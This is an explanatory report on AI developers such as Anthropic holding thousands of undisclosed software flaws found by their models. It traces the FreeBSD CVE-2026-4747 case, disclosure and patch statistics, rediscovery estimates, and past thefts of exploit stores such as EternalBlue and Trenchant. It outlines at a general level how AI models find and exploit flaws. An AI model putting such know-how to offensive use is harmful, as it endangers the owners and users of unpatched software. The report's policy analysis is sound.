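# Frontier AI developers as holders of undisclosed software vulnerabilities

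## What software flaws are and how AI developers came to know so many

A software vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake in a program that lets someone break its security, for example by reading private data or taking over the machine. Finding these mistakes used to take rare skill and a lot of time. Since 2024 AI models have been finding them too. Frontier AI developers (the companies that train the most capable models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) have built up long lists of flaws in other people's software. By November 2, 2026, Anthropic (2026) had reported 5,087 flaws across 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and reuse, and knew of fixes for 629. In December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their models had also found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet.

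Anyone who knows of an unfixed flaw in someone else's software, here called the flaw's custodian, has to decide who else learns of it. When the custodian is a private firm that knows of a great many flaws in software it neither wrote nor owns, the questions are whether anyone fixes the flaws, whether thieves can steal the list, what the law forbids or requires, what governments can demand, and how much power the firm gains.

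### One flaw, from 2008 to 2026

FreeBSD is an open-source operating system that runs on servers. On November 3, 2008, its developers added code that lets a file server check who is requesting files. The code copied part of each incoming message, up to 400 bytes, into a 128-byte space without checking that it would fit. Any excess spilled into neighboring memory, where the processor looks up which instruction to run next, so a sender who chose the excess bytes carefully could control what the server did. *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, Anthropic's published record of the flaw, traces the mistake from FreeBSD 8.0 through to the versions current in March 2026.

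Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model, found it that month. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the simple method used. The researchers put a program's source code in a container with no internet connection, told the model in about a paragraph to find a vulnerability, and left it to work alone. For FreeBSD they also asked for exploits, working code that uses a flaw to do something forbidden. After several hours and hundreds of files, the model produced an exploit that gave an outsider complete control of the server.

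The exploit also helped the defenders. The researchers might have dismissed the flaw if they had only read the code, because compilers usually add a guard against this kind of overflow. Only the working attack showed that the guard was missing here. Nicholas Carlini, who reported the flaw, still checked it by hand, and told FreeBSD's developers he was "like 99% sure" but uneasy, because someone should have caught such a simple mistake years earlier.

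At that moment the flaw was a zero-day, meaning one that the software's owner does not yet know about or has had no time to fix. The dates of what came next are from Anthropic's record, the FreeBSD Project's *FreeBSD Security Advisory FreeBSD-SA-26:08.rpcsec_gss* (2026), and the CVE Program's entry in the public catalog of flaws, *Remote code execution via RPCSEC_GSS packet validation* (2026).

| Date | Event | Who knew of the flaw |
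|---|---|---|
| November 3, 2008 | FreeBSD's developers add the faulty code | Nobody, as far as anyone has shown |
| By March 19, 2026 | Claude finds the flaw | Anthropic |
| March 19 | Anthropic reports it; FreeBSD acknowledges the report the same day | Anthropic and a few FreeBSD developers |
| March 24 | FreeBSD reserves a catalog number and writes the fix | The same people |
| March 26 | FreeBSD releases the fix and a public warning | Anyone who reads the warning |
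| From March 26 | Server owners install the fix, each in their own time | Defenders and attackers alike |
| June 2 | Anthropic publishes its original report | The public, in full detail |

The first two rows are less certain than the others. Anthropic's record dates the discovery to March 20, a day after the company sent its report, so the true date must be earlier. Outsiders can't tell how much earlier, but it was probably no more than a few weeks, because Carlini and colleagues wrote on April 7 that they were presenting the past month's findings. No one can rule out that someone else found the mistake during those 17 years and kept quiet.

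The fix came a week after the report, which is fast. Anthropic had suggested making the space bigger, but the FreeBSD developer markj (2026) instead added a check on the length of the message, as described in the note to the change, *rpcsec_gss*. Such a correction is called a patch, and it protects a machine only once the owner installs it. FreeBSD's developers told users to update and restart, and offered no workaround.

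An N-day is a flaw with a public patch that many machines still lack. In some ways it is the more dangerous kind, because attackers can compare the old code with the new to find the mistake. Carlini and colleagues call the patch "a roadmap to the bug". By April 7, twelve days after the warning, an outside research company had shown that an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, could exploit the FreeBSD flaw with some human guidance.

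Carlini and colleagues wrote that anyone on the internet could take control of a machine running the file server. The FreeBSD Project wrote that only servers with an optional module loaded were vulnerable, a condition Carlini also gave in his own report. The advisory is inconsistent about whether an attacker must log in first, since one paragraph states that this is unnecessary and the next refers to an "authenticated user". Markj agreed with Anthropic in a note that no login is necessary, so the second paragraph looks like a mistake.

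### Who fixes flaws and who numbers them

A company that sells software is its vendor, and the person or group that looks after an open-source program is its maintainer. In *Introducing Project Glasswing*, Zemlin (2026), who heads the Linux Foundation, lists a maintainer's security chores: sorting and fixing bugs, writing and testing patches, and working out how to tell users. He calls this work thankless and says maintainers were under more stress than ever, partly from a flood of AI-written bug reports. Before anyone fixes a reported flaw, someone has to triage it, which means checking whether it is real and how serious it is.

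The FreeBSD flaw's catalog number is CVE-2026-4747. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public dictionary that dates from 1999. According to *CVEs and the NVD Process*, a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the nonprofit MITRE Corporation maintains the dictionary and assigns numbers along with a network of authorized bodies. FreeBSD is one of those bodies, so its developers numbered this flaw themselves. They could reserve a number while withholding the details, as they did for two days in March. If a vendor refuses to request a number or does not respond, MITRE will accept a request from the finder, provided the claim is new and valid.

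The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps sponsor the dictionary and, under the CVE Program's structure, oversees one of its two networks of numbering bodies. CISA also keeps a separate catalog of flaws that attackers have already used, so that defenders know what to patch first. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University mediates when a finder cannot reach a vendor, or when one flaw affects many companies' products and all of them need to be told at the same time. The vendor or maintainer, rather than CISA or CERT/CC, is responsible for writing the patch.

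The yearly total of CVE numbers rose from over 40,000 in 2024 (OpenAI, *Introducing Aardvark*) to more than 100,000 by November 18, 2026 (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*). AI is part of the reason. *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (Google Threat Intelligence Group, 2026) found that AI was measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation. But the CVE list includes only flaws that someone chose to publish. Anthropic counts 230 CVE records among its thousands of findings, because many flaws are still secret and some maintainers ship a fix without announcing it.

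### Who knew of flaws before AI

Four groups used to have most of the knowledge of unfixed flaws. Intelligence agencies used the flaws to break into computers. Exploit brokers are firms that buy exploits from finders and resell them, often to governments. The other two groups were research teams inside large technology and security companies, and independent researchers, who might report a flaw for credit or a reward, or sell it. Criminals also knew of some flaws. Nobody can say how many each group held, because agencies and brokers keep their holdings secret and outsiders tend to learn of a flaw only after somebody has used it.

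Now and then a defender catches such a flaw in time. *A summer of security* (Walker, 2025) described a critical flaw in SQLite, a widely used database program, that only attackers knew about. Google's threat analysts had found signs of it, which the company's AI system used to find the flaw before the attackers could exploit it.

A lack of skill or money kept most people from finding software flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the long survival of many flaws to the small number of experts who could find and exploit them, and Zemlin writes that the best security tools were a luxury for organizations with large budgets.

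### From one flaw to thousands

Google was the first AI developer to announce a software flaw found by its AI. Project Zero, the company's team that looks for such flaws, built an AI agent called Big Sleep with Google DeepMind (Google Project Zero, 2024). An agent is a model that uses software tools on its own to pursue a task. The team gave Big Sleep recent changes to SQLite's code and asked it to look for related mistakes that the developers had missed. It found one that an attacker could probably have exploited. The team reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before the faulty code was officially released.

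The researchers then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing, an older automated method that feeds a program semi-random input until it crashes. After 150 hours of processor time, the fuzzer had not found it. The researchers still thought that a fuzzer built for that particular program would probably do at least as well as their agent.

OpenAI followed in 2025. In June, it wrote in *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) that its systems had already found zero-days in other people's software, and it published a policy for reporting them. In October, it launched Aardvark, an agent that reads code as a human reviewer would, tries to trigger each suspected flaw in an isolated copy, and drafts a patch. By then, Aardvark's findings in open-source projects had received ten CVE numbers.

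AI developers' lists of undisclosed flaws grew long in 2026, at Anthropic partly because the company needed a new way to test its models. In late 2025 its models were close to solving every task in a standard test on known flaws, and they might have seen the answers in their training data. A flaw that nobody has reported cannot be in the training data, so the researchers started testing models on live software. Each success left the company knowing about another undisclosed flaw in someone's product.

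Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* that Claude Opus 4.6 reported its first flaw in the Firefox browser after twenty minutes. The model then found flaws faster than the researchers could check them, producing fifty more inputs that crashed the program while they were checking and writing up the first. Two weeks of work yielded 22 vulnerabilities. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, almost a fifth as many high-severity vulnerabilities as it had fixed in all of 2025.

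Writing exploits was still hard for Opus 4.6. In several hundred attempts, it turned the Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice, and only in a test setup with some of the browser's defenses removed. Ben Asher and colleagues found this gap between finding flaws and exploiting them reassuring, because it favored defenders, but they doubted it would last very long. It closed about a month later, when Carlini and colleagues repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview and got 181 working exploits. The model's ability to write exploits came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided, rather than from training for that task in particular.

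Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It hoped to offer models of that class widely once it had better safeguards to block their most dangerous outputs. By the announcement, the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser, and over 99% of what it had found was still unpatched. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost under $20,000 and turned up a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash machines remotely, along with several dozen other findings.

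Anthropic gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing instead of releasing it generally. They included eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on June 2, reported that the roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, and that Anthropic was admitting about 150 more organizations. In October, Anthropic moved members into a wider program that offers its strongest models to security professionals who qualify.

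The 10,000 flaws found by partners should be counted separately from Anthropic's own list. A partner that scans its own code is the first to learn of a flaw and can fix it. But when Anthropic scans someone else's code, the owner doesn't know about the flaw until Anthropic reports it to them.

### How much of the jump was the model

Skeptics suspected that Anthropic was exaggerating. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 11, 2026) and reached a different conclusion about each of the two skills involved.

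The jump in models' ability to write exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and put Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, similarly calls the model a step up over its predecessors, with the clearest gains in simulated attacks that take many steps.

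On finding flaws, Epoch AI was unsure. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of high- and critical-severity CVEs was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. That looks like proof, but Project Glasswing also brought a great deal of new spending, and older models might have found as much on the same budget. The security startup AISLE claimed that even small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. (Recognizing a flaw is easier than picking it out of a whole operating system, so this counts for less than it may seem.)

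The better counterexample is curl, a heavily audited code library whose maintainers had already run several AI scanners over it. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in curl and raised four false alarms, and curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat the earlier tools. Epoch AI concluded that the model's advantage in finding flaws probably lies in fewer false alarms and better judgment of severity. Both matter a good deal when human checking is the bottleneck.

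If developers found so many flaws because of the model's ability, one or two firms will hold such lists for as long as their lead lasts. If they found them by spending heavily on the search, any developer with a good model and a large budget can compile a list, and several may know about the same flaw without realizing that others do too.

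## How many unfixed flaws a developer holds, and for how long alone

Anthropic publishes the most detailed count of its findings. Its online dashboard gives the number that have reached each stage between a model first flagging a possible flaw and a fix. These are its totals for May 22 and November 2, 2026, with the average daily increase over the 164 days between them.

| Stage | May 22 | November 2 | Increase per day |
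|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 | 91 |
| Reviewed by outside firms | 1,900 | 6,376 | 27 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 | 26 |
| Reported after outside review | 467 | 1,862 | 8.5 |
| Reported directly | 1,129 | 3,225 | 13 |
| All reports to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 | 21 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 | 13 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 | 3.2 |

A candidate is any crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before triage. It can reach the maintainer after an outside security firm (Anthropic uses six) reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report, or Anthropic can send it straight to the maintainer without that check. By November 2 the firms had confirmed 94.2% of the candidates they reviewed.

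Maintainers have received 5,087 reports and, as far as Anthropic knows, have fixed 629 of the flaws, leaving 4,458 unfixed. Anthropic and its contractors may also know of up to 4,147 flaws that maintainers don't, since the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings and maintainers had received only 1,862 by that route. There are also roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or reported.

### Why the totals are rough

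The figure of 4,458 is probably too high. Anthropic wrote in May that it was probably undercounting patches, because it has to spot unannounced fixes by scanning the code with Claude. The total also includes 3,225 reports that no outside firm had checked, some of which will be false alarms.

Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead maintainer, had received 45 reports from Anthropic by November 6, according to Poireault (2026) in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Of the 34 he had analyzed, 19 were not vulnerabilities and six were confirmed as low-severity vulnerabilities. Less heavily audited projects may see fewer false alarms, but the 94.2% rate can't be assumed for every report.

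The figure of 4,147 is an upper bound, because a firm confirms any real bug, even one that someone has already reported or that the maintainer is unlikely to fix (say, because the faulty code normally can't be reached). Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell between October 2 and November 2, mainly because many of the company's reported findings duplicated each other. In early October Anthropic said it had sent maintainers nearly 5,000 unverified reports; the November count of direct reports was 3,225.

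Anthropic also keeps a public ledger with a coded entry for each finding it has reported or plans to report. In November only 193 entries were still unreported, so the number of confirmed flaws that maintainers haven't heard about could be far below 4,147. In May, however, the same subtraction gave 1,259, and Anthropic separately stated that 827 confirmed flaws of high or critical severity were awaiting disclosure, so most of the difference at that time was a real backlog.

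Many of the flaws are less serious than Claude first rates them. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026), Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compared ratings for findings that both Claude and a maintainer had assessed. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that high.

Garrity has also found that the ledger and the dashboard give different counts of fixes. In November he counted 217 fixed flaws in the ledger, about a third of the dashboard's 629, although their counts of reports match almost exactly. He suspects poor record-keeping. Another possible explanation is that the ledger lists a flaw as fixed only once its details are public. That would also make one of his findings less alarming. Between September and November, the ledger gained only 15 fixes, while the dashboard's total rose from 421 to 629.

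In June, the security expert Bruce Schneier called the low patch count "weird". In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026), he objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details. Outsiders still can't check most of the count. But a company trying to impress people would be unlikely to invent such a low number of fixes, so the broad picture of many findings and few patches is believable.

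### Reports outpace fixes

Between May and November, maintainers received about 21 reports and produced about three known fixes a day. The number of reported flaws without a known fix roughly tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Part of that rise comes from a change in what Anthropic counts. The May totals included only Mythos Preview's findings, from a search that began in February. By November, the totals included every Claude model's findings since November 2025. Removing duplicates lowered the totals.

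The ledger listed only about 2,300 reports around the start of September, so more than half of the November total was at most about two months old. Those newer reports were still well within the 90 days that Anthropic's policy normally allows for a fix. But even if all 629 patches were for the 2,300 older reports, maintainers would have patched little more than a quarter of them.

The first limit is human review. Poireault reports that Anthropic said on October 8 it was "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". But review can't be the only limit on Anthropic's side, because the outside firms confirmed about 26 findings a day and only 8.5 a day went on to maintainers by that route. Anthropic attributes the rest of the delay to limited capacity too. It also has a reason to hold findings back, because by May some maintainers had asked it to slow down to give them more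 time to design patches. High- and critical-severity flaws took two weeks to patch on average.

Companies that scan their own code patch flaws much faster than open-source projects do. In three weeks, customers of Claude Security, a scanning product, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says this is largely because the companies were fixing their own software, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

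Anthropic has responded by asking maintainers to do more of the checking. In May it sent unreviewed findings only to maintainers who had requested them. By November it had dropped that condition from its description of direct reports. The share of all reports that maintainers had acknowledged had also fallen by then, from 91% to 71%. In October it launched a scanner that maintainers can run on their own projects, and they sort through the results themselves. Anthropic therefore holds findings alone for less time, but someone still has to work out which ones are real.

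In a pilot, GitHub and Microsoft cut thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports, which they sent privately to six projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*).

At its average rate since May, Anthropic would need just over four years to report every candidate on its list, based on the November totals. In June, Garrity estimated about 2.4 years in *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*. Many candidates will turn out to be duplicates or mistakes and won't need a report, but reviewers still have to check them to know which.

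### What OpenAI and Google publish

OpenAI's figures mostly describe what its tools find, and none gives the number of reports still awaiting a fix. The Hacker News (2026) reported in March that Codex Security, the successor to Aardvark, had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes in 30 days and flagged 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity problems. Much of this was a product test on other people's repositories, whose owners may have seen the results immediately, so these problems can't be counted as flaws that only OpenAI knows about. The company also scans open-source projects on its own initiative, and it-daily put the result at 14 CVEs. OpenAI's *Codex Security now in research preview* describes a preference for high-confidence reports over large numbers of speculative ones.

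Google publishes more about individual reports, but in several places. Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2026) lists each flaw the team has reported, with the product and the date. On November 3, its 2026 list had 44 open reports within their deadline, six open reports past it and 57 closed reports. A closed report usually means that the vendor fixed the flaw, but the vendor may instead have declined to fix it. Big Sleep has a separate public tracker under the same policy, according to Willis (2025).

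Google's security subsidiary Mandiant runs another AI search tool. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that the tool produced tens of thousands of findings in ten months, which led to 12 CVEs and about a dozen more flaws that are being disclosed. Project Zero's list shows how long a vendor has known about a flaw, but not how many findings Google has yet to report, which is the number that matters for judging what Google alone knows.

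### How long the knowledge stays exclusive

A flaw gives its holder an advantage over everyone else only while nobody else knows about it. Even if nobody steals the holder's list of flaws, it can lose that advantage through rediscovery, when someone else finds the same flaw independently.

In a simple model, *n* other searchers each find a given flaw at a constant rate *r* per year. The chance that a particular searcher has not found it after *t* years is e^(−rt). If they search independently, the chance that none of them has found it is the product of those chances, e^(−nrt). Doubling the number of searchers therefore has the same effect as doubling the rate at which each finds the flaw.

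Two studies from 2017 measured the combined effect of all other searchers, *nr*, before AI could do this work. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a RAND Corporation study by Ablon and Bogart of more than 200 zero-day exploits, estimated that outsiders find and disclose about 5.7% of such a stockpile within a year. *Taking Stock*, a Harvard study by Herr, Schneier and Morris of more than 4,300 flaws, put rediscovery at 15% to 20% within a year. The table shows the model's results for these rates and for rates ten times as high. In May several Glasswing partners reported finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before, so a tenfold increase is a reasonable illustration, though not a measurement of rediscovery.

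| Combined rate of rediscovery | Still exclusive after six months | After one year | Time until half are rediscovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 5.7% in a year | 97% | 94% | 12 years |
| Harvard, 15% in a year | 92% | 85% | 4.3 years |
| Harvard, 20% in a year | 89% | 80% | 3.1 years |
| RAND rate times ten | 75% | 56% | 14 months |
| Harvard lower rate times ten | 44% | 20% | 5 months |
| Harvard upper rate times ten | 33% | 11% | 4 months |

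At the historical rates, others would find about 240 to 830 of the flaws on a list of 4,147 within a year. At ten times those rates, they would find 1,800 to 3,700.

The historical rates are probably too low even for their own period, because criminals and intelligence agencies don't announce the flaws they find. Project Zero said years ago that attackers were finding or acquiring many of the flaws that researchers reported, as quoted in TechSpot's *Over 95% of the 1,600 vulnerabilities discovered by Google's Project Zero*.

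The model also treats all flaws as equally hard to find and all searchers as independent. In practice, others find the easy flaws quickly, and a developer can remain the only holder of the hard ones for much longer than the average rate implies. AI also makes searchers less independent, since people who run similar AI models on the same popular projects will tend to find the same flaws.

The ledger contains some direct evidence of rediscovery. By September it listed 18 revealed findings that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them, compared with 202 marked as fixed, or about one for every eleven. In a separate case, AISLE had found and fixed a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it. The ratio can't be applied to the whole list, because such cases come to light among fixed flaws, and it leaves out anyone who found a flaw and kept quiet. Still,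 these findings were months rather than years old, which suggests that the RAND rate is out of date.

### When open-weight models catch up

The number of searchers can also jump, because anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters and run it. Barry (Epoch AI, October 2026) found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Zhipu (also called Z.ai), performed about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, against 165 for Mythos Preview, according to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. They caution that some scores rest on only a few tests.

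Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had measured a similar lag with its own tests. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. The larger set of 70 short tasks gave four to five months. The longer estimate came from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considered weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. AISI also warned that the result did not predict whether open-weight models would match the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

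Writing for Anthropic on September 29, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) judged in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models with abilities similar to Mythos Preview's "have now arrived". Zhipu and its partners were already using GLM-5.3 to search for flaws. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) reported 2,436 verified vulnerabilities in 269 major software projects, including Android, Windows and macOS. Outsiders cannot tell how many of these are also on Anthropic's list.

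A lag of six months doesn't guarantee six months of exclusive knowledge, because rival closed models may have no lag. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored 171 on Epoch AI's index. A capable open-weight model also doesn't expose every flaw on the day of its release, since somebody still has to point it at the right code and pay for the search. But Anthropic's backlog is long compared with the lag. Reporting all 4,147 findings at the average pace since May would take about 16 months, assuming they all needed a report and the outside firms confirmed nothing more.

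## How stores of flaws have been stolen and leaked

A developer can also lose its exclusive knowledge of flaws to a thief, who gets the whole list at once and may leave no trace. Since 2013, thieves have stolen such lists from software companies, intelligence agencies, and the firms that sell exploits to those agencies.

### Spy agencies and their suppliers

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold spying software to governments. On July 5, 2015, an intruder using the name Phineas Fisher published about 400 gigabytes of its files, including working exploits for flaws unknown to the vendors. Within about two days, before a fix was available, criminals had added one of these exploits, for Adobe's Flash Player, to the attack kits they sell each other. Adobe released a fix on July 8, which is very quick for a large vendor, and fixed two more Flash flaws from the files on July 14.

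The most costly leak came from the US National Security Agency (NSA). A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's hacking tools in August 2016, and nobody has publicly established how it got them. The first batch, which seemed to date from 2013, included an exploit for a flaw in Cisco's firewalls that the company hadn't known about. Cisco began releasing fixes within two weeks.

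In April 2017, the Shadow Brokers published exploits stolen from the NSA, including EternalBlue, which targeted the file-sharing service in Windows. Former officials told the *Washington Post* that the NSA had used EternalBlue for more than five years and warned Microsoft only after learning of the theft. Microsoft had released a patch on March 14, a month before the exploit was published.

On May 12, 59 days after the patch, attackers used EternalBlue to spread WannaCry, a program that locked the files on more than 200,000 computers and demanded payment. The attack disrupted hospitals across Britain, and the health department estimated that it cost the health service £92 million. Cyence, a firm that models cyber risks, estimated the worldwide cost at up to $4 billion.

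NotPetya followed on June 27. It started in Ukraine, spread to companies around the world and destroyed data instead of holding it for ransom. The White House put the damage at $10 billion. The leak can't be blamed for all of it, because NotPetya could also spread without EternalBlue. Menn (2017) recalls in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013* that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the NSA's loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles.

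Joshua Schulte, a programmer in the CIA unit that wrote the agency's hacking tools, copied them in 2016, and WikiLeaks began publishing documents about them in March 2017 under the name Vault 7. WikiLeaks held back most of the code, and no attack on the scale of WannaCry followed. Cisco read the documents, found a flaw affecting 318 models of its network switches, and released a fix about two months after they were published. In 2024 a court sentenced Schulte to 40 years in prison for the leak and other crimes. The CIA's internal review found that staff had shared administrator passwords. It also concluded that the agency might still not have known about the theft if a hostile state had taken the files and not published them.

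### Companies' lists of their own bugs

The closest parallel to an AI developer's list is a software company's private database of unfixed bugs. Like the AI developer, the company collects flaws to get them fixed, and its list is dangerous only because fixing them takes time.

Mozilla has given the fullest account of such a theft. Its bug tracker, Bugzilla, is mostly public, but only privileged users can read reports of security flaws. Mozilla's *Improving Security for Bugzilla* (2015) explains that an attacker got into one of those users' accounts, apparently because the user had reused the password on another website, which leaked it. The attacker had access from at least September 2014, and possibly from a year earlier, and read 185 private reports, 53 of which described severe vulnerabilities. Mozilla's logs showed when the attacker opened each report, so the company could work out how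 long the attacker could have used each flaw.

| Time from the attacker's reading the report to Mozilla's fix | Severe vulnerabilities |
|---|---|
| Already fixed | 43 |
| Less than 7 days | 2 |
| 7 to 36 days | 5 |
| 131, 157 and 335 days | 3 |

Mozilla (2015) knew of only one stolen flaw that the attacker had used. It was exploited to collect private data from the computers of people who visited a Russian news site, and Mozilla patched it on August 6, 2015. This flaw was not among the three that stayed open longest, so the attacker had at most 36 days to use it before the patch. By August 27, Mozilla had fixed every flaw on the stolen list that could still harm users. It then required privileged users to log in with two-factor authentication and reduced the number of people with access.

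An earlier engineering decision also limited the harm. *On the Right Fix, and Why the Bugzilla Breach Made Me Proud* (bholley, 2016) describes how Mozilla's engineers had been removing a whole class of security bugs from Firefox rather than patching them one at a time.

Five former Microsoft employees told Menn that a skilled hacking group broke into the company's bug database in early 2013. Microsoft kept the break-in quiet. The database described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other products, and had little more than a password protecting it. The former employees said Microsoft probably fixed the flaws within months. The company also moved the database off the main corporate network and required two logins to reach it.

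Whether the thieves used the database to attack others is disputed. Microsoft compared the dates of later attacks on other organizations with the dates when flaws were entered in the database and when they were patched. Some of the flaws had been used in attacks, but the company concluded that the attackers could have learned of them elsewhere. Three of the five former employees thought the study had too little data to support that conclusion. Their objection is a good one, because Microsoft relied partly on automatic crash reports, and skilled attacks usually don't crash the machine. The study therefore doesn't establish whether the thieves used the database.

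Thefts have continued despite better-known precautions. In 2025, hackers working for a state broke into F5, which makes BIG-IP, equipment that manages and protects network traffic for large organizations. They stole some of BIG-IP's source code and what F5 called "information about undisclosed vulnerabilities we were working on" (quoted in Underhill, *F5 Breach*, 2025). *F5 says nation-state actor breached internal systems, stole BIG-IP development files* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) reports that F5 detected the intrusion on August 9 and disclosed it on October 15. F5 released fixes for 44 flaws the same day it disclosed the breach. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler, investigators have attributed the theft to a spying group based in China and found no sign of tampering with F5's code.

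### Partners who hear early

Microsoft tells selected security companies about flaws shortly before it releases patches, so that they can protect their customers from the day of release. In 2025 it began to suspect that one of these companies had leaked this information.

That May, the Vietnamese researcher Dinh Ho Anh Khoa had demonstrated an attack on SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing server, at a hacking contest. Microsoft notified the partners on June 24, July 3 and July 7, according to Red Hot Cyber (2025), and the first attacks came on July 7. ProPublica reports that Microsoft released its patch on July 8. The patch was incomplete, and Microsoft began issuing fuller ones on July 20. In the meantime, three groups in China, at least two of them linked to the state, broke into SharePoint servers.

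The attackers can't have worked out the flaw from the patch, because they started a day before it came out. Dustin Childs of the security company Trend Micro thought it likely that a partner had passed on the details. But attackers can also find a flaw independently, and the partners weren't the only outsiders who knew of this one, since Trend Micro itself ran the contest. Outlook Business' *Microsoft Probes Whether Chinese Hackers Used Security Alert to Exploit SharePoint Flaw* describes an investigation, not a finding. (Windows Central dates the first attacks to June 24, the day of the first notice, but Microsoft's own analysis gives July 7.)

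Microsoft changed the program anyway. Partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China, now get a written description instead of sample exploit code, according to *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (Paganini, 2025). This makes a leak less useful to attackers, who have to build the exploit themselves, but honest partners also have less to test their defenses with.

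### The insider at Trenchant

Passwords and separate networks do little to stop theft by someone with authorized access. Trenchant, a unit of the US defense contractor L3Harris, finds zero-days and sells exploits for them to the intelligence agencies of the United States and four close allies. Peter Williams, who had worked for Australia's signals intelligence agency, became Trenchant's general manager. From April 2022 to August 2025, he stole at least eight exploit components from the company's secure network and sold them to a Russian broker. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* identifies the broker as Operation Zero.

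The contracts were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency, of which Williams received $1.3 million, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the District of Columbia's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. Prosecutors said he earned more than $2.25 million from Trenchant over those years, according to Zero Day, a security news site. In February 2026 a judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and ordered him to forfeit $1.3 million. In May the court raised the compensation he owes his former employers to $11.3 million. Prosecutors had asked for $35 million, based on Williams's own guess at the value of just two of the tools.

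Trenchant learned of the theft from the FBI, which told the company in October 2024 that some of its tools had reached a foreign broker. Williams had begun stealing two and a half years earlier. Trenchant then had Williams oversee the internal investigation. The company fired one of his subordinates, and Williams kept stealing. He was still dealing with the broker after the FBI interviewed him.

Much less is known about what the buyers did with the tools. Prosecutors said the tools could have given Russia access to millions of devices. Williams's lawyer replied that prosecutors had no evidence he knew or intended that the broker would resell the tools to the Russian government, and that he had picked the ones he thought least harmful. The Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months* doesn't name the products the tools worked against,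 so outsiders can't tell from it whether the vendors have fixed the flaws.

Once exploits are on the market, they can spread widely. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) traces a kit of 23 iPhone exploits through three sets of users in 2025. A surveillance company's customer was using parts of it in February, suspected Russian spies used it against Ukrainians in the summer, and by the end of the year criminals in China were using the full kit to steal cryptocurrency. Google couldn't establish how the kit passed from one group to another. In its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026), the security firm iVerify says it believes the kit was American-made and later leaked or stolen. Apple had patched one of the flaws in January 2024, but the criminals were still using it nearly two years later because some people hadn't updated their phones.

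### What is different for an AI developer

Mozilla, Microsoft and F5 could remove the danger by fixing their own code, but an AI developer that lost its list would have to warn the maintainers of other software and wait for them to fix it. Anthropic's list covers hundreds of open-source projects, and a theft would make all of their unfixed flaws urgent at once. Almost nine in ten of the flaws Anthropic has reported have no known fix, whereas only about a fifth of the severe bugs in Mozilla's stolen reports were still open when the attacker read them.

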